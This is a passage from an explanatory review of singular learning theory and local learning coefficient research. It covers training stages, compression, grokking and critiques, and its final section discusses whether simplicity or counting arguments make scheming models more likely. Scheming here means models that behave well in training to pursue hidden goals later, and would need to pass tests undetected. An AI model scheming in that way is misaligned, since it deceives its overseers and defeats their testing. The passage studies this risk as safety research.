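to the estimate, instead of ½. Summed over directions, this is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, with the pull in place of the prior. At the Pythia settings, a direction with curvature 10 contributes half of what it should, and one with curvature 1 contributes about a tenth. The estimator leaves out much of the contribution of weakly curved directions, even though λ counts each of them in full.

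This may be one reason why the estimates for the Pythia models, which have millions to billions of parameters, are only in the hundreds. Urdshals and colleagues call these values unrealistic. Reading them as λ is also a problem because the learning coefficient describes the limit in which the increase in loss goes to zero. By the estimator's formula, an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the average loss rose by 3.3, which is a very large increase for a language model.

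Absolute LLC estimates for large language models mean little at present. Comparing estimates is safer when the architecture and all the sampler's settings stay the same, and researchers have mostly used the LLC this way.

### Development during training

Much of this work comes from Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. Its main programme is developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training, whereas most interpretability research examines the finished network.

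Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) while training two small transformers (the architecture behind most language models). One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contained several pairs (x, y) from a new linear rule, and the model had to predict the next y.

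They smoothed the LLC curve and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the models' behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

| Model | Stage | What formed | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | Predictions from the previous token alone | Rose |
| Language | 2 | Common sequences of several tokens | Rose |
| Language | 3 | Heads that attend to the previous token | Fell |
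| Language | 4 | Induction heads | Rose |
| Regression | 1 | The best prediction that ignores the examples | Rose |
| Regression | 2 | Learning from the examples | Rose |
| Regression | 3 and 4 | Specialisation to the training distribution | Fell |

(Tokens are the words or word pieces that a language model reads. Heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again.)

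The language model also had a fifth stage, but Hoogland and colleagues don't link it to a comparable change. Other training runs gave similar stages. For the regression model, Hessian statistics did not show the stage boundaries clearly, so the LLC detected something that ordinary curvature measures missed.

The stages in which the LLC rose resemble the Bayesian switch from a simple, less accurate solution to a more complex, more accurate one. The stages in which the LLC fell don't fit this pattern, because the loss was falling too, and a solution with both lower loss and lower λ has lower free energy at any large n. Unless the bounded terms reverse that ordering, a Bayesian posterior would not concentrate on the worse solution first. SGD can still pass through the worse solution because it changes the weights step by step and can reach only the solutions along its path.

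There are two reasons for caution about the stages. First, Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries before looking for matching changes, and a network changes in so many ways during training that some would probably match by chance. Second, the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, which a half-trained network has usually not reached. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by pulling the samples strongly towards the current weights, but this also affects how much each direction contributes to the estimate.

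George Wang and colleagues at Timaeus later developed a refined LLC (2024), which varies only some of the weights, such as those of a single attention head, or measures the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code. In a small language model, curves of the refined LLC over training distinguished heads that went on to do different jobs. The refined LLC can therefore show where in the network a change occurs, which a single number for all the weights cannot.

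### Compressibility

Another way to check the LLC is to use description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a model together with the data encoded by it. A more precise model shortens the encoded data but takes more bits to send.

Urdshals and colleagues use this trade-off to prove that a code exists whose excess length grows as λ log n. Sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of distributions, and a distribution that occupies more of the parameter space gets a shorter codeword. The best grid spacing shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because a coarser grid lengthens the encoded data more than it shortens the description of the model, and a finer one uses bits on distinctions that n data points cannot support. The theorem assumes independent data and a model that can reproduce their distribution exactly.

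They then extend the idea, less formally, to rounding the weights of a trained network. If d is the number of weights and ε the tolerated rise in loss, then

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

A network with a higher LLC should therefore need finer rounding. This argument compares the volumes of a rounding cell and the low-loss region but ignores their shapes. It cannot be taken literally at the estimated values of λ. For λ = 500, a billion weights and ε = 0.5, it implies that each weight needs less than a millionth of a bit.

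Urdshals and colleagues tested the predicted trend on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They rounded the weights to a fixed number of evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Within each model, this number increased with the LLC. Straight-line fits had R² values of 0.98 or more after they excluded some checkpoints where the relation was not linear. The formula predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of levels rather than the number itself, but the two are hard to distinguish over a narrow range.

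Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but for the largest model this trend flattened late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, while adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave a less clear one. Removing attention heads at random and retraining produced curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

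The high R² values are weaker evidence than they appear, because both quantities increase during training, and any other quantity that rises steadily could produce a similar fit. Urdshals and colleagues also plot the number of levels against the training step, and the curves look much the same.

Both measurements also involve perturbing the weights. The LLC estimator perturbs them at random and records how much the loss rises, and rounding perturbs them too. The two should therefore correlate somewhat even if the estimator is far from the true λ. A better test would compare models trained for the same number of steps but with different LLCs. Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments have this design, but they measured test accuracy, not compressibility.

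## Whether training favours simple solutions, and simple in what sense

Watanabe's theorem ranks solutions by their share of the Bayesian posterior, but engineers train networks with SGD. MacKay warned in 1992 that the probability of a set of weights has "nothing to do with the probability that a particular algorithm might converge" to those weights. Only experiments can show whether SGD tends to reach the solutions with the largest posterior share. Those solutions also may not be simple in the ordinary sense. A small learning coefficient λ means that nearly optimal parameters are plentiful around a solution, which could also be true of a complicated function.

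### SGD compared with Bayesian sampling

Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient descent behind the LLC estimator, would sample from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that it samples each basin with probability proportional to that basin's evidence. SGD is also noisy, but its noise comes from the random choice of batches, and a training run may be too short to move between distant basins.

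Early tests nevertheless found close agreement between SGD and Bayesian probabilities. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) trained networks on a Boolean function and found that how often two variants of SGD reached particular functions was similar to the Bayesian probability of those functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard (2020) extended the comparison to a range of architectures and datasets and again found a strong correlation, with smaller differences that depended on training settings. Both studies estimated the Bayesian probabilities with Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks, and neither tested λ.

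In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use λ to explain why some transformers learn a general method and then lose it. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a regression task like the one Hoogland and colleagues used. Each input gave examples of a linear rule with eight coefficients, drawn from a fixed list of M rules. A network can memorise the list and average its rules, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. Alternatively, it can use ridge regression, a standard method that also works for rules outside the list.

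For any finite M, memorising gives the lower loss on the training distribution, though the advantage shrinks as M grows. Memorising also requires storing 8M numbers, whereas ridge regression is the same for every M. At intermediate M, the transformers first approached ridge regression and later moved towards memorising, so their loss on new rules fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues propose a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that shifts towards accuracy during training, so that ridge regression is favoured first and memorising later. They report that LLC estimates support this.

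The pattern resembles the Bayesian switch from a simple solution to a more accurate one as data accumulate. But this is only an analogy, because Watanabe's formula contains the number of data points, not the number of training steps. Ridge regression may also just be quicker to learn. Carroll and colleagues cite a model of a related classification task in which this happens.

### Grokking

Grokking goes in the opposite direction. A network first memorises its training examples, then abruptly begins to generalise long after its training loss has fallen to near zero. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, using two-layer networks that learn addition modulo a prime. Their main experiment used the prime 53, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds. The LLC rose and then fell, while accuracy on held-out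 sums rose sharply and training accuracy hardly changed.

This fits a move from a memorising solution to one with higher posterior probability. But if both solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower LLC should have the higher posterior probability throughout training, given enough data, so the delay must come from how SGD moves through parameter space. Cullen and colleagues treat this as a separate question, and say that a complete theoretical link between the posterior and SGD is still missing.

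Their formulas for λ don't establish the ranking either. For this network, they give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorising and about 80,900 for the generalising solution, the reverse of that ranking. The values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula freezes the hidden layer and counts only the output weights, while the generalising formula assumes that all 1,024 hidden units do distinct work. The generalising value would drop below 27,100 only if the solution used fewer than about 344 distinct units. The evidence for the ranking is therefore the measured LLC curve.

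### Changing the LLC to change the solution

In both of these experiments, researchers tracked the LLC during training. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead tried to change it, then checked which solution SGD found. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested. A network could therefore reach perfect accuracy on the training data either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Its accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because accuracy is close to 1 for nesting and close to 0 for counting.

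Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the LLC of networks that had learned one rule or the other. They then generated more examples of the types that seemed to raise the LLC for one rule and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Higher for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
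| Extra "almost equal" strings | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the networks towards the rule whose LLC had become relatively lower. With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. Wang and Murfet had meant the "almost equal" strings to work by raising the LLC for counting, but the strings worked in a different way.

The extra strings may also have made the nesting rule harder to learn, whatever the rule's LLC, because an "almost nested" string is correct except for two surplus closing brackets at the end. The results on the original data are also hard to reconcile with a strict Bayesian account, since most networks counted brackets but some checked the nesting. For solutions of equal loss, a difference of only 1 in λ gives posterior odds of 10,000 to one at n = 10,000, unless the bounded terms offset it. The LLC seems to influence which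 solution SGD finds without determining it.

### The "Opposing staircases" problem

In September 2026, Levine invited mathematicians to start with deep linear networks, whose training equations have exact solutions. From suitable small starting weights, these networks learn the components of their target one at a time. The learned strength a of a component grows at a rate proportional to a(s − a), where s is its final value. It therefore stays near zero at first and then rises quickly, and components with larger s rise earlier. The loss falls in steps, staying nearly constant while the weights are near a saddle point, from which some directions still lead to lower loss.

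The conjecture is that a measure of complexity rises in steps as the loss falls in steps. The LLC can't be this measure as it stands because its definition requires a local minimum. At a saddle, many nearby parameters have a lower loss, so the volume in the definition doesn't shrink to zero. Levine's problem is to find a replacement, calculate its value at each saddle, and prove or refute that it keeps rising. One candidate uses only the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

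### Skalse's objection

Even if SGD followed the posterior exactly, a low λ might not mean a simple function. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory therefore doesn't explain why neural networks generalise from limited data. Such generalisation depends on the prior and on the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights, and Watanabe's theorem holds for a very wide range of both.

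Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two parameters, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The constant 1 and x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse says that the more complicated solution, x⁴, has the lower λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

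This example doesn't work as described. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. The multiplicity (11 against 7) slightly favours the constant.

A simpler model does show that a more complicated function can have a lower λ. It predicts (1 + u³)x⁴, with a uniform prior on u. At u = 0 the function is x⁴, the loss nearby behaves like u⁶, and λ is 1/6. At u = −1 the function is zero and λ is 1/2.

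Daniel Murfet, a leading proponent of the theory, accepted the general point. In the discussion under the post, Murfet separated the question of how a model with surplus parameters can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so. In Murfet's view, singular learning theory comes close to answering the first and is far from answering the second. It does narrow the second question. For predictions from parameters drawn from the posterior, the expected loss is roughly

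L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is about the loss of the solution and ν is a second constant, the singular fluctuation. What remains is to explain why all three are small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduction is not trivial, but thought that studying the parameter-function map would get closer to an answer.

Other defenders argued that the polynomial model is unusual because its symmetries are the same everywhere. In a ReLU network, some symmetries appear only when the function is simple. For example, if two neighbouring linear pieces line up, the boundary between them can slide along the line without changing the output. Another commenter pointed out that a network four units wide has extra symmetries when a network three units wide generated the data. (The factor models of Drton and colleagues behave similarly.) Skalse replied that these arguments rely on facts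 about neural networks that aren't part of the general theory, but thought that a low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks.

The grokking experiments show that λ depends on more than the function a network learns. Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC rose in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width learned the same addition table.

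The two sides also disagree about large data sets and SGD. Skalse finds the infinite-data limit uninteresting, because classical learning theory already explains generalisation there, but is willing to treat SGD as roughly Bayesian. Murfet sees a bigger gap between SGD and Bayesian learning, and thinks how much data the free energy formula needs is an empirical question. Dmitry Vaintrob describes a case in which a basin around a singularity does not control the free energy in the relevant regime. In that case, to first order, the network behaves as if it drew each unit's incoming weights at random from a fixed distribution.

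### The parameter-function map

In Skalse's own explanation, choosing the weights at random produces a function f with probability roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. A function whose shortest program is 20 bits longer is then about a million times less likely. If SGD resembles random sampling among the weights that fit the data, it will usually find a simple function. Mingard and colleagues develop this account in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

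One commenter objected that part of this holds for almost any model. One can describe a function by describing the parameter-function map and then specifying the region of parameter space that produces the function. A large region takes few bits to specify, so if the map is simple, complicated functions must have small regions. This is also true of polynomials, which can generalise badly. The unexplained fact about neural networks is that many useful simple functions have large regions, which the bound doesn't guarantee.

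### λ and program length

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects λ to program length. The Solomonoff distribution M gives a string of data the probability that a universal computer prints it when fed random bits. Short programs are more likely to arise by chance, so data that a short program can produce get a high probability. Troiani and Murfet prove that, for any computable model, −log M(data), a code length for the data, exceeds the model's free energy by at most a constant. If the model meets Watanabe's conditions, λ is therefore the coefficient of log n in an upper bound on that code length.

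The proof constructs one program that imitates the Bayesian model. The program uses random bits to pick a region of parameter space according to the prior, generates a data point from the centre of that region, and then repeats this with smaller and smaller regions inside the first. The regions shrink fast enough that the error in the log probability at step t is at most 1/t², so the total error is at most π²/6, or about 1.6. The constant covers this error and the length of the program, which includes a description of the model.

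A low λ therefore guarantees a fairly short code if the model itself has a short description. The reverse doesn't follow, because the result is only an upper bound. Data with a very short program can have a high λ in a poorly chosen model. A model built around one complicated function can also have a low λ at that function, because the length of that function's description is counted in the constant. The theorem supports a link between λ and compression, but it doesn't remove Skalse's objection.

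Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* replaces λ with a volume that applies to any amount of data. This is the volume of weights whose log probabilities match those of a reference setting of the weights within ε on every possible input. Let C be the number of times one must halve the prior volume to reach it. Over n predictions, the total loss of Bayesian learning exceeds that of the reference by at most C + nε bits. If C is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, the excess after 100,000 predictions is at most 1,100 bits.

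The bound still holds if the input distribution changes, but it requires the weights to match the reference on all inputs, not just on average. Bushnaq conjectures that learning over programs can do about as well as learning with a network, apart from a penalty for the length of the network's description. Treating a network's bias as a bias towards short programs also requires the converse, which Bushnaq expects to be false for some architectures, such as polynomials. The converse may hold for networks that can simulate a general computer, but Bushnaq found this harder to prove than expected, even for transformers that write out their reasoning.

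### Simplicity arguments about scheming

AI safety researchers use simplicity to predict which goals a trained model will have. A scheming model behaves well in training to pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines an argument that simplicity favours such models. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well in training, so some of the goals that lead to scheming may be simpler than the one its developers intended. According to a related counting argument, scheming is likely because so many more goals lead to it.

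Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject the counting argument because the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually generalise. This objection works against a count that gives every function equal weight, but the number of functions can still matter when the weights differ. On Skalse's account, a function of complexity K has a probability of about 2^(−K), but there can be up to about 2^K such functions, so a large group of complicated solutions could together be as probable as one simple solution.

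In Watanabe's formula, the number of separate solutions matters less as data accumulate. If a million separate regions of parameter space contain equally good schemers, their number lowers the group's free energy by 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. With 10¹² data points, an honest solution with the same loss could offset this if its λ were only 0.5 lower. If the schemers' λ were 0.5 lower instead, their lead would double. The counting argument therefore needs a claim about the total volume of each group, as do critics who want to show that scheming is unlikely.

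The simplicity argument works only if a simple goal makes the whole network simpler, by whatever measure training follows. A goal that takes few words to state may still require a complex network. A schemer also has to work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal, and this reasoning may add more complexity than the simpler goal removes. The result could depend on whether simplicity is measured by program length, parameter volume or λ.

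The LLC measurements described so far don't settle the matter, because none of them compares a schemer with an honest model that performs equally well, and existing LLC estimates for large language models are unreliable as absolute values. The bracket experiment shows only that SGD can favour one of two rules with the same training loss, and that the LLC can help predict how a change in the data will affect which rule networks learn. Most of the original networks did not learn the nesting rule, which would be the wrong outcome for a developer who wanted it.

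Bushnaq's bound gives little reassurance about schemers, even though it allows for changing conditions. It limits total excess loss, but a model can do great harm with a single action that adds only a few bits to this total.

Levine notes that singular learning theory does not imply that the selected solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut that works only on the training data. The standard illustration is an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, so the agent learned to move right, and it kept moving right when the coin was elsewhere. Levine poses predicting such outcomes as an open problem, even for a network with two hidden units.

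Two networks can do equally well on the training set, compute their answers in different ways, and then generalise differently. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that ordinary testing therefore can't assure safety. They want alignment research to focus on how structure in the data shapes structure inside the network.

Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment is an early attempt to put this into practice by choosing data that make an unwanted solution relatively more complex. To find those data, they first needed networks that had learned each rule, which they told apart using strings left out of training. Doing the same for scheming would require known examples of schemers and a test that a schemer could not recognise and pass.
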